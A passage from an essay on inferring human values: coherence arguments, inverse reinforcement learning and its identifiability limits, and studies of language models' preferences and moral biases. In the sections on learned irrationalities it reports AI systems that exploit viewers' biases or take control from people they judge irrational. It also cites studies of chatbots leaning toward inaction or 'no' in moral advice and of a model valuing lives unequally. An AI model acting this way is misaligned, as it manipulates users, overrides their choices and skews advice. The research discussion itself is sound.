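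Thornley also has an answer to the money pump. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid it by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. The job-seeker may still swap the better accounting offer for skydiving, but she will then refuse the original offer. She doesn't have to give up anything she prefers to follow this rule. The same rule would stop the climber from paying to get her first permit back, but only by making her refuse a trade she prefers.

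Some of Thornley's readers objected that "coherence theorem" had always been used more loosely, for results showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating choice must be consistent in some respect. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "straightforwardly wrong" and said Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other versions of the exploitation argument. Gustafsson's defence of completeness depends on a principle that Thornley's rule breaks, which is roughly that options someone can no longer take should not affect what she does next.

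That principle is hard to accept for the people in this dispute. Someone who has promised to go back for a man has a reason to go that she would not have had without the promise, even if everything ahead of her is the same. A defender could count the promise as part of the outcome and call her consistent again, but he would then need some limit on what else counts. The argument works best against circular preferences, which few rescuers or climbers seem to have. It does not show that a person with two incomparable loves, or an AI system built to respect them, must rank one above the other.

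### What a utility function can represent

A utility function can easily represent most of the wider goods that climbers seek, such as mastery or a finished goal. Nozick's symbolic utility fits only if the modeller counts the meaning of an act as part of its outcome, so that tossing a coin to decide whether to rescue a man has a different outcome from simply going or staying. Signalling is easier to represent because a ruler's reputation is an ordinary outcome. For people who value the pursuit itself, the function has to score the whole history, so that climbing a mountain and flying to the top get different utilities.

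A model needs more than a utility function to account for errors. If a donor gives to a named child and would regret it after seeing the figures, a utility function fitted to her gift treats the mistake as something she wanted. The modeller has to describe what she wants separately from how she goes wrong, and the axioms don't determine how to divide her behaviour between the two.

Commitments are the hardest case. A utility function can usually reproduce what a committed person does, as it did for the squadron. It cannot do so if her rule is absolute, or if her commitments conflict and neither is better. Some philosophers think that nothing is lost when the function succeeds. James Dreier compares a moral theory and its consequentialised version to 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, two names for the same temperature. Others think the translation reverses the explanation. W.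 D. Ross held that we think broken promises bad only because it is wrong to break them, whereas the consequentialised theory explains the wrongness by the badness. Defenders of consequentialising reply that reasons for acting do come from reasons to prefer one outcome to another.

Dreier's comparison with two thermometers marked in different units seems to me to fail where two people agree about every case so far for different reasons, because they could later disagree, while the thermometers would always show the same temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks an act is right if God wills it, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. He agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If he came to believe that God willed cruelty, he would have to call cruelty right, but the utilitarian would not.

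The reason for a preference is therefore the main thing a utility function omits, even when it fits every choice. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a model that keeps some of this information by recording which properties of an option and of the situation a person responds to. A bare utility function doesn't distinguish between two airmen who always fly when a comrade is down, even if one flies because he owes it to the man and the other because he couldn't face his squadron if he stayed. If Hambleton had radioed that nobody else should die for him, the first airman might have felt released from his duty, but the second would still have had to face his squadron.

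## What a learning algorithm would infer from such choices

An algorithm trained on those two airmen's choices would get the same flights from both, and couldn't determine from the flights alone whether either man was making a mistake. Its inferences about their values would depend heavily on its model of how people make decisions.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning suits chess, where a programmer can set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Writing down a reward for scrambling an egg is much harder. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a person doing the task and looks for the reward function that best explains their behaviour.

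Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual set-up. The modeller lists the situations a person can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. The algorithm tries out a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and calculates how much reward someone with that function could expect from each action in the long run, counting later rewards for less. It then compares what such a person would do with what the real person did, and adjusts the numbers until the two match as closely as possible.

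Since people don't always do what is best even by their own standards, most researchers assume that choices are noisy. In the usual model, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(β × its utility):

P(act) = exp(β × U(act)) / [sum of exp(β × U) over all available acts]

U is the act's utility, including its expected later effects, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better act. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best act. When β is 1 and one of two acts has a utility 1 higher than the other, they choose it 73% of the time. Researchers also call this model Boltzmann rationality.

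Economists arrived at almost the same formula independently, but they interpret the noise differently. In their models, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random because the observer doesn't see everything they see. So an unexpected flight might be a lapse, or the pilot might have known something about the weather that nobody wrote down.

The method can work well on a large scale. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But travellers make similar trips every day and few people dispute their goal, whereas costly projects are rare and people often disagree about their purpose.

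### A rescue with two explanations

Suppose a rescue has a 50% chance of saving one man and kills two rescuers on average. Staying at base scores 0, and β is 1. A learner that counts all lives equally scores the rescue at 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. It therefore predicts that the squadron will attempt the rescue with probability exp(−1.5) / [exp(−1.5) + 1], or 18%.

Suppose the squadron actually goes on about 82% of such missions. The learner could fit this rate by adding a bonus of 3 for not abandoning anyone, which raises the score to +1.5 and the prediction to 82%. It could instead multiply the value of the stranded man's life by seven, which gives 3.5 − 2 = +1.5 and the same prediction. More data on rescues with these odds would not distinguish the two explanations.

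Rescues with worse odds are more informative. If the chance of success falls to 10%, the squadron still gets the whole bonus for trying, but the extra weight on the man's life counts for much less because he will probably die even if they try.

| What the learner assumes | Score at 50% | Squadron goes | Score at 10% | Squadron goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally | −1.5 | 18% | −1.9 | 13% |
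| Bonus of 3 for not abandoning anyone | +1.5 | 82% | +1.1 | 75% |
| Stranded man's life counts 7 times | +1.5 | 82% | −1.3 | 21% |

A learner that started by assigning equal probability to the bonus and the extra weight would assign about 98% to the bonus after observing the squadron go on three missions in a row at the worse odds. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for a series of yes-or-no decisions, showing that an observer can identify someone's preferences more easily when the decisions are more uncertain. In the rescue example, a leader who chose without noise and gave the man a weight of 7 would go only when the chance of success was above 2/7, or about 29%. An observer who found the odds at which the leader switched between staying and going could calculate the weight.

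But this still doesn't show why the leader gives the man's life extra weight. He may sincerely believe that someone alone and in danger has a much stronger claim than the men sent to fetch him. Or he may believe that all lives count equally, but hearing the man's voice on the radio makes this life feel seven times as important when he decides. Either leader would multiply the value of the man's life by 7 whatever the odds or the expected losses, so they would always make the same choices. Yet a helpful planning system should find aircraft for the first leader and remind the second that his crews have families too.

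The inference also depends on what the leader believes. A leader who counted lives equally but thought the mission was safe and certain to succeed would score it at +1 and, with a β of 1.5, would also go 82% of the time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travel preferences, notes that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have childcare duties or no transport. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's whole model of the world, which an observer can recover only in part.

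### Why any values can fit any behaviour

The most general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy π is what they would do in every possible situation:

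π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given. They also assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help.

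A pilot who always flies to a stranded comrade may want to save him and choose sensible ways of doing it. He may instead want nothing and fly purely out of habit, or he may want to do exactly what he does, whatever that is. He may even want his comrades to die and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the habit explanation only has to reproduce the pilot's behaviour and attach an empty set of wants, so it is about as short as any explanation could be. The program for the pilot who wants the opposite of what he does needs only two more minus signs than the one for the sensible pilot. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer than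 the habit explanation, because it has to record how large each bias is and when it appears. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the strange explanations of a person's choices are simple, provided complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, but it only conjectures that the sensible explanation is more complex. It supports the conjecture by noting that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple formula for separating values from mistakes. Even without the conjecture, favouring simple explanations can't distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite.

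Behaviour also leaves some less harmful ambiguities. Doubling every utility and halving β changes no prediction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, even when the decision model is right, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each situation that a person gains on arriving and loses on leaving. Ignoring discounting, a climber who felt a thrill worth 5 on reaching high camp and a pang worth 5 on leaving it would climb exactly like one who felt neither. The ambiguity between values and biases is worse because it affects what a system should do to help.

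People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. For example, nobody seriously thinks the rescuers wanted Hambleton dead. A learning algorithm could start with such assumptions and infer the rest from data. But people disagree about whether extra concern for a known victim is a value or a bias, so a designer who built in either view would be taking a side.

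### When the decision model is wrong

A roughly correct decision model may not lead to roughly correct values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes in the model a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes people always choose the best act can tolerate none. One that uses the noisy-choice model can still work out which acts are best for someone, even if their choices are noisier than expected, as long as that person chooses the best act more often than any other.

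This protects the learner from occasional lapses but not from a lasting bias. A leader who thinks all lives count equally, but whose feelings send him on 82% of the missions in the example, makes the worse choice far more often than the better one. Because the noisy-choice model assumes that frequent choices are good ones, the learner would mistake his bias for a value.

The learner also needs accurate odds. Skalse and Abate show that moving reward between an act's possible outcomes doesn't change an algorithm's predictions if the average stays the same. That is why the bonus and the extra weight fitted equally well at 50%. Before subtracting the two lives lost, the bonus gives 4 for success and 3 for failure, while the extra weight gives 7 and 0, and both average 3.5. If the leader gave the man's life a weight of 7 and rightly put the chance of success at 50%, but the learner's estimate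 was 10%, it would need a weight of 35 to explain why the leader went.

Assumptions about patience can have an equally large effect. Suppose a mason gives a year's work to a church that will take a century to finish, and cares only that it is eventually finished. If each year of delay makes the finished church worth 1% less to him now, it must be worth at least 2.7 years of work to him on completion. If each year makes it worth 5% less, it must be worth at least about 169 years of work. Neither figure applies if he works because he enjoys carving stone.

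A learning algorithm that assumes a slightly wrong discount rate can infer very wrong preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the mistake in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, at which point the two are almost unrelated. A small mistake about the effects of actions can lead to an equally large error. In 2022 they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to only slightly wrong preferences.

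These results describe the worst case, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the problems by limiting which reward functions the learner considers, although the true one must be among them. They think inverse reinforcement learning should be "used cautiously" when the aim is to understand what someone wants. If the aim is only to copy an expert, inferring the wrong values may do no harm.

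A good fit doesn't show that the decision model was right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some reward function can explain any policy as noisy maximisation, provided the policy gives every act at least a small chance. The function is well defined, and an algorithm can calculate it efficiently. But if the person doesn't choose that way, the function may not describe what they want.

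### Modelling known biases

One response is to build known mistakes into the decision model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the paper's method inferred preferences together with specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people become especially impatient as a reward gets close.

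Summit fever shows how this could help. Suppose reaching the summit is worth 6 to a climber and getting down safely is worth 10, but she divides each value by 1 plus the number of hours she must wait for it. The evening before the climb, the summit is 21 hours away and safety 25, so they are worth 0.27 and 0.38 to her, and she agrees to turn back at two o'clock. At two o'clock, the summit is one hour away and safety five, so they are worth 3 and 1.67, and she keeps climbing. A learner that allows only for noise might infer from her choice on the mountain that she values the summit more than her safety. A learner that includes hyperbolic discounting can also explain why she agreed to the turnaround time, and infer that she values safety more.

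This works because the bias makes her break a plan she made, and the learner can observe this. The leader whose feelings multiply the value of a man's life by 7 shows no such inconsistency if he feels the same way every time. Even with the climber, the learner has to assume that the numbers 6 and 10 reflect what she really wants and that her impatience is a mistake. Another interpretation is that she learns how much she wants the summit only when it is in front of her.

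Another possibility is that people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A system that treated every early choice as a preference would misjudge that person's tastes. The crews who first flew towards Hambleton were also learning, since they knew little about the guns.

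Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. In the first case, the observer knows only that the person's choices get closer to the best ones on average. The observer can work out which act is best by copying the person's last choice, but can't reliably tell how much better it is than the others. In the second case, the person makes noisy choices based on estimates that become accurate over time. Once the scale is fixed, the observer can estimate how much better one act is than another from how often the person chooses each. For some other measures of success, the paper offers only conjectures.

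With rescues, the strength of the preference matters most. We already know that the squadron would rather save a man than leave him, but not how many other lives it would risk to do so. The guarantees also improve as the observer sees more choices, but a crew might attempt such a rescue only once. They hold only if the person eventually learns their true rewards, which rules out a lifelong bias.

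### When irrationalities pass for values

Suppose a system makes the wrong inference and acts on it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that AI systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. They illustrate this with a simulated video service that chooses from 1,000 new videos a day. Each video has five features that viewers enjoy to different degrees, such as its genre and characters, and five that merely keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a viewer watches a video to the end is:

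exp(−D² − T²)

D is the distance between the video and the viewer's preferences, and T is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on that viewer. Watching is worth 10 − 100D² to the viewer, regardless of T, and doing something else is worth 0.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results for 150 simulated viewers. A system that had full information about each viewer and was designed only to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, but viewers lost an average of about 2.4 units each time. A system that chose the video each viewer would like best got it watched only 46% of the time, but viewers gained about 3 units. If the first system's designers took viewing as proof of what people wanted, they would think it was doing much better than the second.

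The simulation can't show how common this is, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance that tricks were worth nothing to viewers. They cite an experiment with real users in which some clicks came from people who couldn't find the information they wanted. A system that tried to increase clicks would have made that information harder to find.

A fundraising system could make a similar mistake. If it found that certain photographs raised more money, it might infer that donors cared more about the children in them, and look for similar photographs. Some donors might agree that they cared more about those children, but others would be horrified to learn how the system had chosen which children they helped. Replications have found that showing a victim's face has little general effect, but such a system could look for the individual donors it did influence.

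Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values directly is safer than learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour, because a system that knows people's biases can exploit them. This is a problem for the approach of Evans and his colleagues, in which the learner must know about a bias to correct for it.

Treating a value as a bias can be just as harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system trying to satisfy a person's inferred wants can score higher by taking control away from someone it models as irrational. A system that classified a squadron's loyalty as a bias might ground the helicopters and count this as serving the crews.

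### Predicting values that nobody has shown

Even a learner that interpreted every past choice correctly would have to infer what people value in new cases. Suppose a crew were stranded on the Moon. Nobody has attempted a rescue there, so no behaviour shows directly how much people would risk for one. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. A learner that predicts events wrongly will eventually see what happens, but it may get no comparable correction if it extends someone's values wrongly.

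Streaming services predict which unfamiliar songs a listener will like by comparing them with other listeners. This method won't work for an event with no precedent, but people can still predict each other's values in such cases. De Font-Reaulx remarks that he has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is sure the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy.

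He argues that values have a structure that makes such predictions possible. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things they want. He writes the value of an outcome o as:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome in itself, and x₁ to xₙ are other outcomes that it affects. In its simple form, the impact of o on x is the difference o makes to expected value:

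Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 40% to 10%. Her expected loss falls from 4 to 1, so the impact is +3. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 because it is unpleasant, being vaccinated is worth 2.5 overall. A system given how much she dislikes flu and what she believes about vaccines could predict her choice without any record of her visiting a clinic.

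An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and offer her an injection she doesn't need. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the habit of representing values as a utility function, which omits that Miriam wants the vaccine for the sake of her health.

His method should work well when people pursue a project for its effects. Given that Kennedy mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, a system could have predicted that he would accept another space project that did so. Because people value lives, it would also predict that they want a crew stranded on the Moon to come home.

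The formula works less well when a person can give no further reasons. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. Only r(o) is left at that point, and the formula can't predict it. If a climber says she climbs for fitness or reputation, those effects account for part of the value, and a system could estimate r(o) as the remainder. But if r(o) is most of the total, as it seems to be for many costly projects, the system must measure most of the value rather than predict it.

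A modeller could try to predict r(o) from something more general, such as loyalty. If a squadron never leaves an airman behind, it will probably not leave a sailor behind either. But flying back for a man is itself loyal, and doesn't cause loyalty in the way a vaccine prevents flu. De Font-Reaulx's full formula counts only what an outcome causes, so it would need another kind of link to account for this. The system would also have to judge what counts as loyalty in a new case. People might disagree about whether sending an uncrewed ship to the Moon with little chance of success is enough to count as loyalty, and calculating the effects of sending it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

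### Evidence beyond choice

The most obvious evidence to add to people's behaviour is the reasons they give for it. A leader could tell the system whether he thought all lives counted equally and how likely he thought the mission was to succeed. Gorman and Armstrong warn that people often don't say what they really want, and many climbers and rescuers struggle to say anything useful. More specific questions might help, such as whether a pilot would be content for a safer crew to go instead.

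In principle, researchers could also infer what a person wants from how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand that only four tens would beat. If she wants to win money, she calls his bet because the cards make four tens unlikely. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she may call because his confidence convinces her that he has them. The act is the same, but anyone who could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted. To do this with a human brain, however, researchers would first have to know what each part of the reasoning process meant.

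Second thoughts are more practical to study. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in the Allais gambles, and people disagreed. Some changed their minds when the psychologists argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that judgements of rationality vary even within one person, and note that the order of questions also affects how people judge their own values.

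Such changes can still be informative. Suppose someone shows the squadron leader the likely losses and reminds him that his crews are people too. If he counts all lives equally and the weight of 7 was a bias that the reminder removes, he should then go on 18% of similar missions instead of 82%. If he still goes on 82%, the weight looks more like a value. Pressure to agree could sway him, so researchers would need to check that any change lasted.

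Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because what people say after a correction is also behaviour. To learn from it, a designer has to assume that someone's calm and informed judgement is a better guide to their values than their first reaction. This assumption is easier to accept than a fixed rule about whether rescues are mistakes, because it lets the people concerned decide. But it is still an assumption about values, and someone who thinks a good rescuer shouldn't stop to reconsider might reject it.

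Regret needs similar care, because people regret bad luck as well as bad decisions. Any leader who lost a helicopter would wish it had not gone. Norris said he would do it again, but he had brought both his men back. It helps to ask exactly what someone would change. Colonel Muirhead's later view that slow rescue aircraft should face only weaker defences suggests that he had misjudged the danger, not that he had cared too much about getting Hambleton back.

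## What language models have absorbed about human motives

Norris's remark that he would do it again gives evidence of his motives that the flight logs do not. Language models, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, learn from remarks like this as well as from records of what people did. Their training text also includes climbers' memoirs, interviews with rescuers, and arguments about whether a health service should pay for a dying patient's drug. They might therefore learn things about human motives that an algorithm could not learn from behaviour alone.

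### What stated reasons add

The two leaders both gave a stranded man's life seven times the usual weight, one from conviction and the other from a rush of feeling. They would order the same missions, but they might write different letters home. The second leader might admit that he had thought only of the voice on the radio, and that he now worries about what he asked of his crews. A system that read both letters would have some reason to treat the two men differently.

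The written record of human motives is lopsided. Publishers like stories about rescuers who succeed or die trying, so few books are about crews that sensibly turned back. People also tend to explain their actions after they know how things turned out. They can be wrong about their own reasons even when they have nothing to be proud or ashamed of. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people believed that urgency decided whether they wanted an AI to draft an email, but their preferences depended more on how much effort the email would take.

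A model could use what it has learned from this text to predict that a squadron will go back for a downed airman, to explain that the crews feel bound by a promise, or to give that promise some weight when a commander asks what to do. It may do one of these well and the others badly. For example, it might describe the crews' loyalty accurately and still advise the commander to consider only how many lives are at stake.

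### Predicting what people will choose

The best-known test of how well language models predict people's choices is *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, from an earlier experiment. They asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which gamble a participant would pick.

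Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which gambles people would choose. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions matched those choices only moderately, at 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

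Several later studies measured what models choose for themselves, which tests how they weigh options more than how they predict people's choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than the safe option, and 3% of the time when it was worth less. For the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs. Neither result shows whether newer models still overestimate how rational people are.

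Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested predictions by giving six models a description of someone's preferences and asking how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model predicts that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop. If both tickets cost $250, she should prefer the direct flight until its price rises by $100. If the model predicts that she would switch after a $40 rise, its answers are inconsistent.

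Ford and colleagues found large contradictions of this kind, and averaging repeated answers did not remove them. No single utility function could reproduce a model's estimates. The test doesn't show which estimates were wrong, because it compared them only with each other, not with what anyone paid. It also assumes that the traveller's preferences fit a utility function in dollars, which may be fair for flights but is doubtful for a rescue.

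A system can also predict choices without any information about the reasons for them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small model trained only on sums. Its internal representations helped to account for people's choices between gambles, especially when probabilities and amounts appeared in the sums about as often as they do in real life.

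### Explaining the choice

Liu and colleagues also tested a simple kind of explanation, using an earlier psychology experiment in which people saw someone choose one set of objects over others and judged what that person liked. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about the same 47 observations, its judgements correlated with theirs at 0.97. When people interpret a choice, they assume others are more rational than they are, and the model's interpretations fitted the same assumption.

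Language models seem to have picked up from text some of the shared assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, people use to infer each other's motives. This is encouraging, but those assumptions are least useful where people disagree, as they do about the rule of rescue.

A convincing explanation may also be wrong. *A moral Turing test* reports that participants often could not tell moral justifications written by language models from those written by people. They also agreed more with justifications they believed were human, whoever had written them. The study did not test whether the justifications gave the real reason for anyone's choice.

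Some researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants, hoping to learn why people choose as they do. This works only if the models reach their choices in a similar way. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran about 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement.

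Every model chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, as people do. Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. They could check for both changes in ten of the models, and found them together in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. So the models' choices apparently shifted for different reasons than people's do. A researcher who had looked only at the choices would have missed this difference.

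### Advice that leans towards doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of models' and people's moral choices. The researchers gave four models and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against a better overall result. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers asked models either to imitate people's decisions or to advise on them, so the results mix predictions of what people would do with advice on what they should do.

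The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. When following a rule conflicted with getting a better result, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking the rule. A second experiment, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". A third experiment found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

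If a commander asks a model whether to send a rescue helicopter, both biases favour keeping it at base. If the helicopter is already in the air and he asks whether to call it back, a model that leans towards "no" will favour letting it continue. He could get opposite advice about the same odds without noticing that his wording had produced it.

These biases probably come from chatbot training rather than from the text. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and only the version trained to be a helpful chatbot showed the strong biases. The version trained only on text did not, nor did one further trained on data from psychology experiments. A model may therefore have learned how people feel about leaving someone behind, then learned from later training to give cautious advice anyway.

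Even smaller changes of wording can alter a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change the model's answer, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views were untenable. This sensitivity is clearly not a value, but it is harder to decide what to do about biases that models share with people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that someone has to decide which of these biases models should keep, and that this is an ethical choice. One option is to keep the biases that work well in practice, but people who disagree about the rule of rescue would also disagree about what counts as working well.

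### Victims and sunk costs

A model that learns about human motives from text also learns what psychologists have written about them, including claims that later turned out to be weak. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can find the parts of a news story likely to bias its readers, a task closest to explaining what moves people. One of the biases it covers is the identifiable victim effect, defined as a "far stronger" response to a named victim than to statistics. Replications have found almost no such effect in general. A model that does well on this part of the benchmark has learned the textbook account of readers, and might predict real donations badly.

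*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's moral character more highly if that person had been the victim of a minor harm. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, and was generally at least as large as the increase in people's ratings. The experiment didn't test whether the models would spend more to save a named victim.

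In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, for the sunk cost effect. Bose asked it whether to continue business projects, with and without earlier spending. People are roughly 35 percentage points more likely to continue when they have already spent money, but the model showed no such effect. Bose also cites a study of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible. These experiments measured the models' own decisions, so a model that doesn't show the effect still might not predict that a human director would finish building a plane that was bound to fail.

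Another of Bose's experiments shows how easily weighing and predicting get mixed up. In a study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them had. When Bose presented this setup to gpt-oss-120B as a routine task, the model never followed the group. When he described it in the instructions as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes giving the right answer and then overriding it. Two Llama models behaved almost the same under both descriptions.

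gpt-oss-120B may have recognised the experiment and produced the response expected of a participant. If so, its apparent choice was a prediction about people. The name alone may also have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose worked alone and tested sunk costs on only one model, but the problem affects any study that gives models well-known tests. *CogBias* (2026), for example, draws on Arkes and Blumer's sunk-cost scenarios, published in 1985.

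### Utility functions fitted to models' answers

If models have absorbed human values from text, their preferences might form a consistent pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer. This measures how models weigh outcomes against each other, though only in answers to hypothetical questions.

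Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome a range of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

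Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve for the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. A planner who maximised expected utility would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and taking a gamble with equal chances of saving one or a hundred, although the gamble saves about fifty on average. Few people would defend that policy, but it resembles the behaviour of donors who offer about as much to help one child as to help twenty.

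Critics doubt that these numbers are stable. A model asked which state of the world it prefers may answer which news it would rather hear, not whom it would save. In one rerun of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate was about six American lives to one Japanese life with the original question, but 1.7 to one when the question was reworded so that the people not chosen would die. The new wording arguably describes different outcomes, so some change is reasonable, but a commander would presumably mean the second question.

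Even stable answers would not show that the utilities affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the main test, the sponsor would reward the winner by funding an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

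| First prompt compared with second | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urged to do well, not urged | 77% |
| Called "world-class", called "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 41% |

The models could write better when urged to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to their writing. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence on a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. These results are compatible, since a model might work longer without writing better.

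*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions much better than its stated preferences did. In the games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), every model took more for itself than its earlier answers implied. So a model that ranks loyalty above money in a questionnaire may not give loyalty the same weight when it plans a mission.

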